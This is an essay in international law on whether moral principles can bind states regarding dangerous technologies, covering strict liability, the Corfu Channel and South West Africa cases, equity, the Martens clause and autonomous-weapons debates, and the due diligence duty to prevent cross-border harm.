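Suppose a government laboratory studies a dangerous virus and takes every reasonable precaution, but the virus escapes and kills people in another country. Under the ordinary law of state responsibility, the government owes compensation only if it broke a rule, and a careful government may have broken none. Many people would think it should pay anyway, because it created an exceptional danger for its own purposes and the victims did nothing to cause the harm. Lawyers call this strict liability, meaning liability without fault.

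Comparing national laws gives initial support for a general principle of strict liability for dangerous activities. In 1868, in *Rylands v Fletcher*, the House of Lords held an English mill owner liable when water from his new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, although he had not been careless himself. The Russian and Chinese civil codes impose strict liability for especially dangerous activities. Germany does so by statute for named activities, including nuclear plants and work with genetically modified organisms. In 1987, after a gas leak in Delhi, India's Supreme Court went further and denied hazardous enterprises the exceptions to strict liability that English law allows.

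Other decisions have limited or rejected strict liability. In 1947 the House of Lords refused to apply its strict liability rule to a munitions factory where an explosion had injured an inspector inside the building. Australia's High Court gave up the English rule in 1994 and absorbed it into the law of negligence. A court would have to decide how much legal systems can disagree before a principle is no longer "common" to them. Most of these systems share something narrower than the moral idea, roughly compensation without proof of fault for a short list of exceptionally dangerous activities, which in some systems includes virus research.

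Transposition to international law is harder to judge. Strict liability between states is clearly possible, because the 1972 convention on damage from space objects makes a launching state absolutely liable for harm on the ground. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in January 1978, Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars. It relied on the convention and also argued that absolute liability for high-risk activities had become a general principle in the sense of Article 38. The Soviet Union paid three million in 1981, and no court ruled on the argument.

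State practice counts against Canada's view. States have accepted strict liability one activity at a time, and have usually placed it on private operators such as shipowners and nuclear power companies. No state brought a claim against the Soviet Union for the Chernobyl accident of 1986. In 2006 the International Law Commission recommended that operators of hazardous activities be liable for damage without proof of fault, but its principles were non-binding and placed the main liability on operators rather than states. This suggests that governments think they are strictly liable only where they have agreed to be.

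That reluctance does not necessarily rule out strict liability under the Commission's test, which requires a principle to be compatible with the international legal system but not formally adopted. A bold court could find that strict liability passes, but a cautious one would probably say that a compatible principle must fit the existing law of responsibility, which generally requires a breach. It would be no easier to establish strict liability as a principle formed within the international legal system, because it is not a basic feature of international law.

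National laws make whoever runs a dangerous activity pay for the harm it causes. If this principle were transposed to international law, it would cover a government that runs its own laboratory, but it might not cover one that merely hosts a private company doing the same work. It would also deal only with compensation after the harm, and would not give a neighbouring country the right to stop the experiments.

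### Mines in the Corfu Channel

International judges have sometimes relied on a moral consideration without going through such steps. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the strait between Albania and Corfu, and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove that Albania had laid the mines, but the International Court of Justice found in 1949 that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge. The Court held by eleven votes to five that Albania was responsible because it had given no warning.

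The 1907 Hague convention on naval mines applied in wartime, and Britain and Albania were at peace, so the Court based the duty to warn on "general and well-recognized principles". It named freedom of maritime communication, each state's obligation not to knowingly let its territory be used to violate other states' rights, and "elementary considerations of humanity, even more exacting in peace than in war".

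This is as close as the Court has come to deriving a legal duty from a moral idea. The judges did not survey national laws or say which part of Article 38 they were applying. But they did not rely on humanity alone. The other two principles were already familiar in law, and the states at the 1907 conference had accepted a duty to warn shipping in wartime. If a state at war must give notice of its mines as soon as military needs permit, it is difficult to see why a state at peace may withhold a warning. The Court used the moral consideration to extend an accepted wartime duty to peacetime, an easier case that states had not settled.

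The reasoning also applies to newer dangers, within limits. A government that knew of a leak from a weapons laboratory on its territory would owe its neighbours a warning, whether or not a treaty covered that laboratory. But Albania's duty depended on knowing of a definite danger, and a duty to abandon research that might one day cause a disaster would go considerably further. In 1986 the Court used the principles behind the same Hague convention against the United States, but that case also concerned mines, which the United States had laid off Nicaragua's ports without notifying shipping.

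People who want judges to act on moral grounds less often quote another part of the 1949 judgment. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the strait for mines without Albania's permission, which Britain defended partly as a way to secure evidence for an international tribunal. The Court held unanimously that the sweep violated Albanian sovereignty. Britain's good purpose did not give it a legal right to act, even though its own sailors had died.

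### South West Africa and Judge Tanaka

In the South West Africa case of 1966, the International Court of Justice said it could take account of moral principles only if they were given "a sufficient expression in legal form". Ethiopia and Liberia had asked the Court to rule against apartheid in the territory, and in 1962 it accepted jurisdiction by eight votes to seven. Four years later, after its membership had changed, the Court dismissed the claims because it found that neither country had a legal right or interest of its own in how South Africa treated the inhabitants.

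Some national systems let any member of the public sue to protect a common interest, an action called *actio popularis*. The Court said that such a right might exist in "certain municipal systems of law" but was unknown to international law, and that Article 38 did not import it as a general principle of law. In the International Law Commission's terms, the right failed the first step because only some countries had it, and arguably failed the second too.

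Judge Kotaro Tanaka of Japan dissented. He addressed the question that the majority had avoided and concluded that apartheid was illegal. He noted that Article 38 requires recognition of a general principle but does not mention consent. He considered recognition to be "of a very elastic nature", so a principle did not have to be recognised by every nation or through an official act, and it bound even states that denied it. He thought human rights existed independently of any state's will, and that the clause on general principles had therefore extended international law beyond legal positivism.

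Tanaka drew on natural law, but he also observed that virtually every national legal system guarantees equality before the law. He reasoned that this guarantee permits different treatment where a relevant difference makes it reasonable, as when a state protects a minority's language, but that race alone does not justify it. Because the principle was already part of national law, South Africa could not object that it was foreign to law.

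The comparative half of Tanaka's argument fits the Commission's conclusions fairly well. Equality before the law is common to legal systems across the world, and a state can apply it to a territory it administers under an international mandate. His appeal to natural law fits less well, because the Commission still requires every general principle to be recognised. The legal scholar Wolfgang Weiß finds that the conclusions do not reflect the shift towards basing legal obligations on values. He does welcome the category of principles formed within international law, because it offsets the emphasis on state recognition.

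The 1949 and 1966 judgments can be reconciled. In the Corfu case, legal rules in a related area already reflected considerations of humanity, and those considerations supported a duty to one injured state. In the 1966 case, the claimants sought both a duty and a right for uninjured states to enforce it. The law has since moved towards the claimants' position. In 1970 the Court accepted that states owe some obligations to the international community as a whole, including protection from slavery and racial discrimination. On 30 July 2026, the International Law Commission added the identification and legal consequences of such obligations to its programme.

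For catastrophic technologies, the question of who can bring a claim matters more than the sentence about legal form. Before a disaster, no state has been injured, although every state is at risk. If only injured states could bring claims, no state could enforce even a valid general principle in time to prevent the disaster.

### Equity

Equity means fairness in a particular case. Aristotle described it as correcting law where law fails because it is general. International lawyers distinguish equity that a judge uses within the law (infra legem), beyond it (praeter legem) and against it (contra legem). Whether the judge needs the parties' permission depends on the kind of equity.

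Equity within the law is uncontroversial. In 1986 a chamber of the International Court of Justice drew part of the border between Burkina Faso and Mali. The documents did not show where the line crossed a pool near the village of Soum, so the judges divided the pool equally. They described this use of equity as a way of interpreting the law in force. Sometimes the rule itself requires fairness. When Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands disputed the North Sea continental shelf, the Court held in 1969 that the law required them to divide it by equitable principles. A line equally distant from each coast would have given Germany a small share because its coast curves inwards. Fairness between generations, which judges have recently used to interpret climate duties, is another example of equity within the law.

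This kind of equity could be useful after a disaster. In 2022 the Court ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo 325 million dollars for its part in a war that had destroyed much of the evidence of individual losses. The Court set overall sums within the range the evidence suggested, taking equitable considerations into account. A court could estimate the damage from an engineered epidemic similarly. But Uganda's liability was already established, and equity only helped to set the amount.

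A judge who uses equity beyond the law supplies a standard where no rule exists, as an ethical principle would have to do to fill a gap. The chamber in the Burkina Faso case declined to do this. Manley Hudson, an American judge, made the best-known argument for it in a 1937 dispute over water from the river Meuse. The Netherlands complained about a Belgian lock while operating a similar one itself. Hudson thought a state should not be able to complain of conduct it also engages in, and argued that equitable maxims like this one enter international law as general principles. On his view, equity beyond the law needs the same recognition as any other general principle and adds little to it. If he was wrong, it is hard to say where a judge would get the authority to use it.

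Equity against the law would let a judge set aside a valid rule because it is unfair. International courts may not do this on their own initiative, but states can authorise something close to it. Under Article 38, the parties to a case may agree to let the Court decide ex aequo et bono (according to what is fair and good), without being confined to existing law.

No state has asked the International Court of Justice to decide a case on the basis of fairness rather than law. Bolivia and Paraguay gave this power to a group of presidents from the Americas in 1938, to settle their border after the Chaco War. When Ethiopia and Eritrea created a boundary commission in 2000, they expressly denied it that power. Governments seem willing to let someone else decide what is fair when they want to end a war, but otherwise prefer to know the rules in advance.

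Two neighbouring states could still use the procedure for a technology that existing law does not cover. If one planned to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere and the other feared that this would disrupt its rainfall, they could openly ask judges to balance their interests even though no rule already existed. The decision would bind only those two states, though the particles would spread much further. The state planning to spray would also have little reason to agree to the procedure, because it could go ahead if there were no judgment.

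### What recognition lets through

The moral ideas accepted as general principles of law are mostly about fair dealing. They include good faith, the duty to repair wrongfully caused damage, and the rule that nobody may judge their own case. These principles appear in many legal systems because people in very different societies accept them. They have some bearing on dangerous technologies. For example, a government judges its own case if it assesses the safety of its own weapons programme and then treats its verdict as binding on the countries at risk.

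More specific principles are harder to derive from national laws. Comparing those laws could hardly produce a numerical ceiling on the risk of mass death, because countries that set such ceilings choose different figures and many set none. The principle that no one may impose an irreversible risk on people who have no say would have more support if it required only that they be heard. Many countries give residents a hearing before the authorities approve a dangerous plant, but very few give them a veto. A court might therefore derive a duty to hear the states at risk, but it would have no basis for letting them forbid the project.

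The recognition requirement also excludes new principles, however good they are. This is a problem for technologies such as solar geoengineering, because countries that have not agreed on international rules for them often have no national rules either. Root would have regarded the delay as a safeguard, and he had a point, because the requirement would block a principle that a powerful government had invented to restrain its rivals as well as a sound principle of caution.

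The delay could end without a treaty conference. If many countries in different regions separately required an independent licence for experiments that make viruses more transmissible, a court could in time find a principle common to their laws. A government that refused to attend a conference on the subject could not stop other parliaments from legislating. It could still argue that the principle does not transpose to international law, since no international body issues licences, and under present law it would probably win.

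## The Martens clause and the public conscience

States agreed in the Martens clause that the principles of humanity and the public conscience matter in war when no treaty rule applies. The clause is the closest treaty law comes to a general permission to fill gaps with ethics, but lawyers have argued for more than a century about how much it permits.

### A compromise in 1899

In 1899, delegates at a peace conference in The Hague were drafting rules for war on land and could not agree on how to treat civilians who took up arms against an invading army. Small states, which expected to be invaded, did not want an occupier to punish these civilians as criminals for acting patriotically. Germany and Russia, which were more likely to be occupiers, disagreed. Hayashi (2008), in *The Martens Clause and Military Necessity*, explains that a declaration in the preamble broke the deadlock. This declaration,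 the Martens clause, is named after Fyodor Martens, an international lawyer in the Russian delegation. It said that in cases the new rules did not cover, people would remain under principles of international law resulting from established usages, "from the laws of humanity, and the requirements of the public conscience".

This wording postponed the dispute about armed civilians. The delegates had no broader aim, since the preamble linked the declaration especially to the two articles on who counts as a combatant. The clause also did little for armed civilians. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg still accepted that the German army could lawfully execute captured partisans who did not meet the conditions for combatants. Members of organised resistance movements did not gain treaty protection as prisoners of war until the Geneva Conventions of 1949, and then only if they met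 certain conditions.

States nevertheless repeated the clause in a second Hague convention in 1907, in the four Geneva Conventions, and in the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The most important modern version is in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty on wars between states. Under it, where no international agreement covers a case, civilians and combatants keep the protection of legal principles that come from custom, from "the principles of humanity" and from "the dictates of public conscience".

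The 1977 drafters strengthened the clause by moving it from the preamble into the first article of the treaty and dropping the phrase about waiting for "a more complete code". Russia later argued before the International Court of Justice that the clause had become redundant because states had completed the code in 1949 and 1977, but the newer wording makes that argument hard to sustain.

A companion treaty on civil wars, Additional Protocol II, mentions humanity and the public conscience but not custom. Its drafters apparently thought there was not yet enough state practice in civil wars to establish custom. The omission counts against the view that humanity and conscience are just other names for custom.

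### What lawyers read into it

On the narrowest reading, the clause confirms that customary law still binds states on matters a treaty does not cover. Britain took this view in the nuclear weapons case, arguing that opponents of the weapons still had to identify a customary rule against them. Meron (2000), in *The Martens Clause, Principles of Humanity, and Dictates of Public Conscience*, cites a similar American position. Critics object that this reading makes the clause pointless, because custom would bind states anyway.

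The reminder can still be useful in court. In 2002 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia heard a case against commanders accused of failing to punish their subordinates' crimes. The defence argued that states had not wanted commanders to be responsible for such failures in civil wars, because Additional Protocol I contains that rule but Additional Protocol II, which covers civil wars, does not. The judges cited the Martens clause in rejecting this argument, and found the rule in customary law.

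A slightly bolder view treats the clause as a reversal of the Lotus principle, so that a state may not assume it is free to act just because nothing prohibits the act. Articles of War's *Study 2.0 Featuring the Martens Clause* lists this among the narrow readings but points out that it leaves open how to fill the gap. After citing the clause, Germany's 1992 military manual similarly states that an act of war is not necessarily permissible just because no agreement or custom expressly prohibits it. This removes a government's easiest excuse, but a commander still cannot learn from the manual whether a particular weapon is lawful.

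Other lawyers use the clause to interpret existing rules. The Italian judge Antonio Cassese, who presided over the Yugoslavia tribunal's *Kupreškić* case in 2000, defended this approach. Under that judgment, courts must define the scope of any imprecise rule of humanitarian law (the law that limits how people fight wars) by reference to humanity and public conscience. *Principles of Humanity* (Staiano 2025) also treats the clause as an aid to interpretation and reports a more recent example from the International Criminal Court. In the case of the Congolese militia commander Bosco Ntaganda, the judges held that raping members of one's own armed force could be a war crime. They relied partly on the clause, reasoning that humanitarian law exists to reduce suffering in armed conflict. A critic might reply that a criminal court should not extend an offence this way, since people need to know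 in advance what they can be punished for.

The *Kupreškić* judges also used the clause to make custom easier to prove when deciding whether customary law forbids reprisals against civilians, which are otherwise unlawful attacks made to force an enemy to obey the law. They admitted that they could not find widespread and constant state practice against such reprisals, but held that the clause allowed states' acceptance of a rule to count for much more than their practice. Hayashi reports that this was extremely controversial, partly because some states had explicitly denied that the rule was custom. Requiring less state practice is easier to defend when practice is merely sparse than when states openly reject the rule.

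On the most ambitious reading of the clause, humanity and public conscience are sources of law in their own right. Judge Shahabuddeen defended this reading in his 1996 dissent, and Human Rights Watch relied on it in *Losing Humanity* (2012), an influential report calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. If this reading is correct, an ethical principle that expresses the public conscience can bind states in war without a treaty or custom. Hayashi finds a hint of it in the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in the case between Nicaragua and the United States. The Court applied basic standards of humane treatment as "fundamental general principles of humanitarian law". It cited the clause and considerations of humanity but did not examine state practice. However, the Court formally found that the United States had breached customary law.

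Those who argue that the Martens clause makes humanity and public conscience independent sources of law often quote the tribunal that tried managers of the Krupp steel company in 1948, which called the clause "much more than a pious declaration". They less often mention that the tribunal found it hardly needed the clause, because the written Hague rules already forbade what the managers had done. The judges in *Kupreškić* also rejected the independent-source view, because international practice did not support it.

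### The 1996 remark about technology

In its opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice described the clause as "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology". Advocates of new weapons bans like this remark, but the judges gave no example of a weapon that the clause had outlawed, and they cited the clause only to support applying humanitarian law to nuclear weapons.

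That was still useful, because Britain and France had both declared that Additional Protocol I restricted only their conventional weapons. Under the Court's reasoning, customary law restricted their nuclear weapons too, so the clause kept an old body of law in force for a new technology.

The General Assembly's repeated resolutions condemning nuclear weapons were about as much evidence of a worldwide public conscience as anyone could expect to find. If public conscience were an independent source of law, the Court should at least have asked whether this was enough, but it considered the resolutions only as evidence of custom.

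The text and the cases best support using the clause to interpret vague rules and to prevent states from treating the absence of a rule as permission. The narrow reading does not explain why the drafters mentioned conscience, and no international court has prohibited a weapon based on the clause alone.

### The case against autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Activists believe armed forces have already used autonomous drones in a few conflicts, though not widely. The drones that kill large numbers of civilians in Ukraine and Sudan mostly still have human operators.

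Human Rights Watch developed the argument for a ban on autonomous weapons in *Heed the Call* (2018). The report argues that the clause applies because no treaty deals specifically with these weapons. The principles of humanity require combatants to treat others humanely and respect their dignity. A machine feels no compassion and cannot understand the value of a life, so letting it decide to kill violates those principles. The dictates of public conscience also support a ban, because most people, many experts and many governments reject such weapons.

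Whether the Martens clause applies at all is debatable. The rules that already protect civilians in war cover autonomous drones as much as rifles, and Russia argues that these rules are sufficient. If a drone cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, a court can find its use unlawful under those rules without relying on the public conscience.

The clause matters most for a weapon that complies with all these rules. Suppose an autonomous drone identified soldiers more reliably than any human pilot and killed fewer bystanders. Existing rules would seem to permit it. Anyone who still objected would have to show that the law does not settle whether a machine may decide to kill. Otherwise they would be asking to change the law rather than to fill a gap in it.

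Opponents of autonomous weapons think there is a real question here, because the people who wrote the older rules assumed a human would apply them. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that algorithmic decisions about life and death are "a moral red line". She did not think better technology could remove the problem. The legal scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell reaches a similar conclusion from natural law in *Banning Autonomous Weapons*. She argues that only a person can feel compassion, and that respect for human dignity therefore requires a person to be present at the decision to kill.

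The American government has replied that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties. O'Connell doubts this because a system that learns may choose targets nobody foresaw, but she would oppose even a predictable one. Her argument from dignity is attractive, though soldiers already kill people without seeing them or thinking about them individually. An artillery crew fires at a map reference, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. A defender of the ban can answer that the crew chose the target. That answer is harder to give for mines, but many supporters of the ban would condemn them too. Most states agreed in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines, in a treaty whose preamble mentions the public conscience.

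It is also unclear which rule the principles of humanity would support. Staiano notes that lawyers have proposed deriving either a complete ban on fully autonomous weapons or a requirement of meaningful human control. These could differ a good deal in practice, depending on how control is defined. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey defines meaningful control strictly, as requiring full awareness of the situation, the ability to notice unexpected changes, time to deliberate and the power to stop the attack. O'Connell thinks his standard amounts to a ban. A government could define control more loosely, for example as approving a general area and a type of target, and claim to respect the same principles.

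The philosopher Robert Sparrow raised another difficulty on the ICRC's blog in 2017. In humanitarian law, "principles of humanity" has a technical meaning, roughly that armed forces do not have unlimited choice in how they fight and must spare civilians. In that sense, the phrase refers to rules that an accurate autonomous weapon might satisfy. Sparrow opposes these weapons, partly because they could start a war by accident, but he did not claim to have shown that the principles of humanity or the public conscience rules them out.

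The danger of accidental war is also the best reason to include autonomous weapons among technologies that could cause a catastrophe. Two opposing systems that respond to each other faster than their commanders can intervene might threaten humanity, particularly if the countries that own them have nuclear weapons. A drone that kills one soldier without compassion may violate the soldier's dignity without posing that threat. The danger of accidental war therefore supports keeping humans in control even if the argument from dignity fails.

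### Weapons reviews

Governments have reason to decide what the clause means before any court does, because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to determine whether a new weapon would violate international law. According to Staiano, the ICRC says that a weapon covered by no existing rule is contrary to the clause if it inherently contravenes the principles of humanity or the dictates of public conscience. A reviewer who accepted this view would have to reject such weapons on moral grounds.

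Australia is one of the few countries that explicitly include humanity and public conscience in these reviews, but in 2018 it said it read the clause narrowly, as preserving customary law. It had seemed to take a broader view in the nuclear weapons case, when its foreign minister asked the International Court of Justice to judge the weapons against general principles of humanity. Governments may find it easier to read the clause broadly when the weapons belong to other countries.

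### Geneva, November 2026

In November 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations. The coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But the convention's parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal.

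Russia delayed the opening of the conference by objecting to the agenda, and the United States proposed five years of discussion on non-binding guidelines. On 21 November, after a week of talks, the delegates announced a compromise. A group of government experts will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead.

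The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", while the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules. Both reactions are reasonable, because states agreed to write a text after more than ten years of talks, but governments that oppose a treaty can still insist at the end that the text remain voluntary.

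The decision makes it hard to claim that autonomous weapons are already illegal under customary law. Countries that develop the technology have openly resisted a binding rule, and many governments that want one argue that existing law was not designed for automated targeting. A judge who found a complete ban in the Martens clause would give the majority what it had just failed to win through negotiation.

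However, the 1899 delegates wrote the clause because they too had failed to agree on a rule, and they declared that this failure did not leave people unprotected. The Geneva compromise therefore does not entitle the United States or Russia to say that states have approved autonomous weapons. Until the experts finish, the clause can support a strict interpretation of the existing rules. For example, it can support the view that a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will attack has not taken the required precautions to spare civilians.

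### How to find the public conscience

Anyone who relies on the dictates of public conscience needs evidence of what those dictates are. Shahabuddeen thought a court should look at authoritative sources such as General Assembly resolutions. These are easy to consult, but governments often vote for texts that commit them to little. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. The United States opposed a treaty but voted in favour of the resolution because it mainly expressed concern and asked for a report.

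Another possibility is to ask the public. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter published a survey of 1,000 Americans in which 55 per cent opposed fully autonomous weapons (39 per cent of the whole sample strongly) and 26 per cent supported them. The survey gave campaigners some of their first figures, but it does not show what people in other countries think.

The polling company Ipsos ran a much broader survey for Human Rights Watch in December 2018, polling nearly 19,000 people in 26 countries. It told them that the weapons would select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike the drones then in use, and asked how they felt about the use of such weapons in war. Overall, 61 per cent were opposed and 22 per cent in favour. Majorities were opposed even in countries whose governments resisted a ban, with 52 per cent against in the United States and 59 per cent in Russia.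 When Ipsos repeated the survey in 28 countries two years later, 62 per cent were opposed.

These results are fairly consistent, and they indicate that objections are not confined to activists. Two-thirds of the opponents in 2018, or about 40 per cent of all respondents, said that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. This moral objection was therefore widespread but not a majority view. Ipsos surveyed people online, so its respondents in poorer countries were more urban and educated than the population as a whole.

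Sparrow doubts that polls of this kind could establish a legal standard. Nobody has a reliable way to find out what most of the world's people think, and few respondents know much about the weapons. Opinion can also change quickly, and a law based on it would change too. His most damaging objection is that people's answers depend on how a pollster frames the question.

### When the answer changes with the question

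The political scientist Michael Horowitz tested this in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). Earlier surveys had asked Americans about autonomous weapons without giving any context. Horowitz ran two experiments in which groups read about different circumstances. People became significantly more willing to develop the weapons if they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them if this would protect American troops.

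In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), a later experiment with Americans, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka examined why people oppose autonomous weapons. Attitudes depended significantly on whether people believed that these weapons made more mistakes than weapons with human operators. The researchers found only limited evidence that concern about human dignity increased opposition to the weapons. This weakens Human Rights Watch's argument, which depends on the public objecting to a machine making the decision at all, however accurate it is.

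Survey experiments on the use of nuclear weapons have produced more disturbing results. In 2013 Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino described a terrorist nuclear laboratory to Americans and asked whether the United States should destroy it with conventional or nuclear weapons. About 19 per cent preferred the nuclear strike when both options had the same chance of success, and about 51 per cent did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed.

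In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino asked Americans about a hypothetical war that the United States could win either by a ground invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers, or by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender. 56 per cent preferred to use the bomb if it would kill 100,000 civilians, and 48 per cent if it would kill 2 million. In each case, nearly 60 per cent said they would approve if the president ordered the strike.

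Deliberately killing civilians to force a surrender is one of the clearest violations of humanitarian law. If majority opinion in a survey were the public conscience, the clause could count in favour of a war crime. The clause can only add protection, which rules out that result, but then opinion polls would matter only when they supported restraint. Sagan and Valentino also surveyed only people in the attacking country. Iranians would presumably have answered differently, and a conscience that belongs to humanity has to include the people who would be bombed.

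The experiments are consistent with people having stable moral views. Horowitz and the later researchers mostly changed the facts, not just the words, and a sensible person may judge a precise weapon differently from an unreliable one. Someone who accepts a weapon because it protects soldiers may also be acting on a moral concern for their lives. It would be much harder to excuse people for changing their answer only because the same machine was called a "killer robot".

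But even reasonable changes of mind weaken the argument for an absolute ban. If the public opposes autonomous weapons because it expects them to make mistakes, its objection supports a reliability standard, with human control until the weapons can meet it. And if people drop an objection as soon as their own side benefits, it seems too weak to be called a "dictate" of the public conscience.

### Deliberation instead of polling

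Sparrow suggests distinguishing the "conscience of the public", the sum of individual opinions, from the "public conscience", which emerges from open debate. People who have to give reasons to others cannot rely only on their own interests, so a conclusion that survives discussion among people with different perspectives deserves more weight than a poll result. He would include expert opinion but treat it with some suspicion, because many experts on new weapons come from the countries that develop them and have close ties to the military.

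This is a better account of what the clause requires, and researchers could partly test it. They could bring together randomly chosen citizens from countries on each side of the Geneva dispute, let them question military lawyers and survivors of drone attacks, and record their views before and after. If most participants still rejected an accurate autonomous weapon after hearing that it might save lives, the claim about public conscience would be much stronger. The government experts could consider such evidence in 2027 and 2028.

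Deliberation would still leave some difficulties. Someone has to choose the participants and decide when the debate has gone on long enough, and the assemblies might disagree. The strength of evidence needed also depends on how a judge uses public conscience. A judge can rely on a broad tendency in opinion to choose between two plausible interpretations of a rule, but would need something close to worldwide agreement to treat public conscience as a source of law that binds governments that reject it.

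### Outside armed conflict

More basically, the clause applies only to armed conflict, which limits its use for most dangerous technologies. It protects civilians and combatants so that, as the ICRC's casebook explains, people affected by armed conflict are never completely without protection. As it stands, the clause does not apply to a company training an advanced AI model, a university laboratory altering a virus or a government attempting solar geoengineering, because none of them is fighting a war.

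The Martens clause can apply to some peacetime work through weapons reviews, because Article 36 applies when a state studies or develops a weapon, not just when it uses one. A ministry designing an autonomous drone in peacetime must therefore ask whether using it in war would be lawful. But these reviews do not cover dangers a weapon might pose before any war begins, such as a leak from a military laboratory. Nor do they cover a commercial AI system until armed forces want to adopt it.

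One persuasive moral argument for extending the clause relies on its purpose. The 1899 delegates did not want silence in a treaty to leave people at an invader's mercy, and someone killed by an engineered virus in peacetime is no less deserving of protection. The International Court of Justice has also described considerations of humanity as more exacting in peace than in war.

The Martens clause offers weaker legal support for limits on dangerous technologies than for limits on war, because states accepted it for war, where other rules already limit what they may do. Judges can use the principle of humanity to interpret the existing ban on attacking civilians. Geoengineering has hardly any specific rules to interpret, so the principle would have to supply the whole standard. War also differs morally from research. An army sets out to harm people, while a virologist usually hopes to save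 them, so a principle that restrains armies may be too strict for virologists.

Conservationists have tried to create a peacetime version of the clause. In 2000 the International Union for Conservation of Nature, whose members include governments and private organisations, urged states to endorse a Martens clause for the environment. The clause would protect the biosphere under principles derived from custom, public conscience and humanity's role as steward for present and future generations, until states complete an international code of environmental protection. Such a clause could cover geoengineering, and perhaps the release of engineered organisms, but the proposal was only a recommendation. The International Law Commission adopted its own environmental version in 2022 as part of a set of principles on armed conflict.

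## Ethical principles in the interpretation of existing duties

States have accepted many duties whose exact content they left open, such as a duty to take "appropriate" measures or to use reasonable care. An ethical principle can help decide what such a duty requires for a particular laboratory or aircraft. The principle doesn't have to be law itself, because the duty already binds the state. Unlike the Martens clause, the most useful of these duties apply in peacetime.

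### How judges read treaties

The main rules for interpreting treaties are in Articles 31 and 32 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Courts treat these rules as customary law, so they also apply to countries that never joined the convention, such as the United States. An interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter must also consider the parties' later agreements and practice, and any relevant rules of international law that apply between them. Records of the negotiations can be used to confirm the result, or to determine the meaning if the result is obscure or absurd.

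Moral principles are not on this list, and the reference to other relevant rules covers only rules of law. In 2006 a panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO) read that reference even more narrowly. The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained about European delays in approving genetically modified crops, and the European side relied partly on the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on genetically modified organisms. The panel did not consider itself bound to take the protocol into account, because some WTO members had not joined it. On that reading, hardly any environmental treaty could influence trade law, since almost no treaty includes every state.

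Interpreters have a better basis for considering moral ideas when they look to a treaty's purpose or to words whose meaning can change. In 2009 the International Court of Justice interpreted an 1858 treaty that let Costa Rica navigate a Nicaraguan river for purposes of "commerce". Nicaragua argued that this meant trade in goods, as it had in 1858. The Court answered that states using a general term in a treaty of unlimited duration normally expect its meaning to evolve, so Costa Rica could also carry tourists.

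The Court had already reasoned this way about an openly moral phrase, the "sacred trust" over South West Africa. In 1966 it refused to derive new rights from the phrase, but in 1971 it held that the concept was by definition evolving and read it in light of later law on self-determination. The moral idea was in the original text, and later law gave it content. This technique fails when states use a term in a settled, narrow sense. For that reason, the Court declined in 1996 to extend the old bans on poison to nuclear weapons.

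### The duty to prevent harm to other states

New technologies often fall outside every treaty, so the open-ended duty that matters most for them comes from customary law. This duty requires a state to use all means at its disposal to keep activities on its territory from causing significant damage to another state's environment. The International Court of Justice restated it in paragraph 132 of its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025.

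The duty is one of due diligence, so a court judges the state's conduct and not the result. A government that takes every reasonable precaution, including inspections, has complied even if its virus escapes. The standard is much older than environmental law. In 1872 arbitrators in Geneva found that Britain, a neutral in the American Civil War, had failed to use due diligence when British shipyards supplied the *Alabama* and other warships to the Confederacy. They thought a neutral should take care in proportion to the risk its failure would create for the warring sides. In 1941 another tribunal held Canada responsible for damage to land in Washington State caused by sulphur dioxide from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia.

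A state can breach the duty only if it knew of the risk or should have anticipated it, and had some power over its source. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, draws these conditions from the case law. It also cites the finding in the Corfu Channel case that a danger's presence on a state's territory does not by itself prove that the state knew about it.

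In 2001 the International Law Commission set out how a careful state should proceed with a hazardous activity. The state should require prior authorisation, assess the risk, notify the states likely to be affected and give them up to six months to reply. If consultations fail, it may still go ahead, but it has to take their interests into account. The Commission's articles are not binding in themselves, though courts have accepted several of these steps as custom. For now, the articles give people exposed to a serious risk from abroad a hearing through their government, but not a veto.

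A state can break these rules without causing any proven damage. In 2015, the International Court of Justice found that Costa Rica had breached international law by building a road along its border with Nicaragua without first assessing the effects on the river there, even though Nicaragua could not prove significant harm. Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, points out that no court has yet found a breach of the forward-looking duty of prevention itself in the absence of harm. The 2015 judgment comes close, but it concerned a missed procedure, and the judges did not hold that the road was too dangerous to build.

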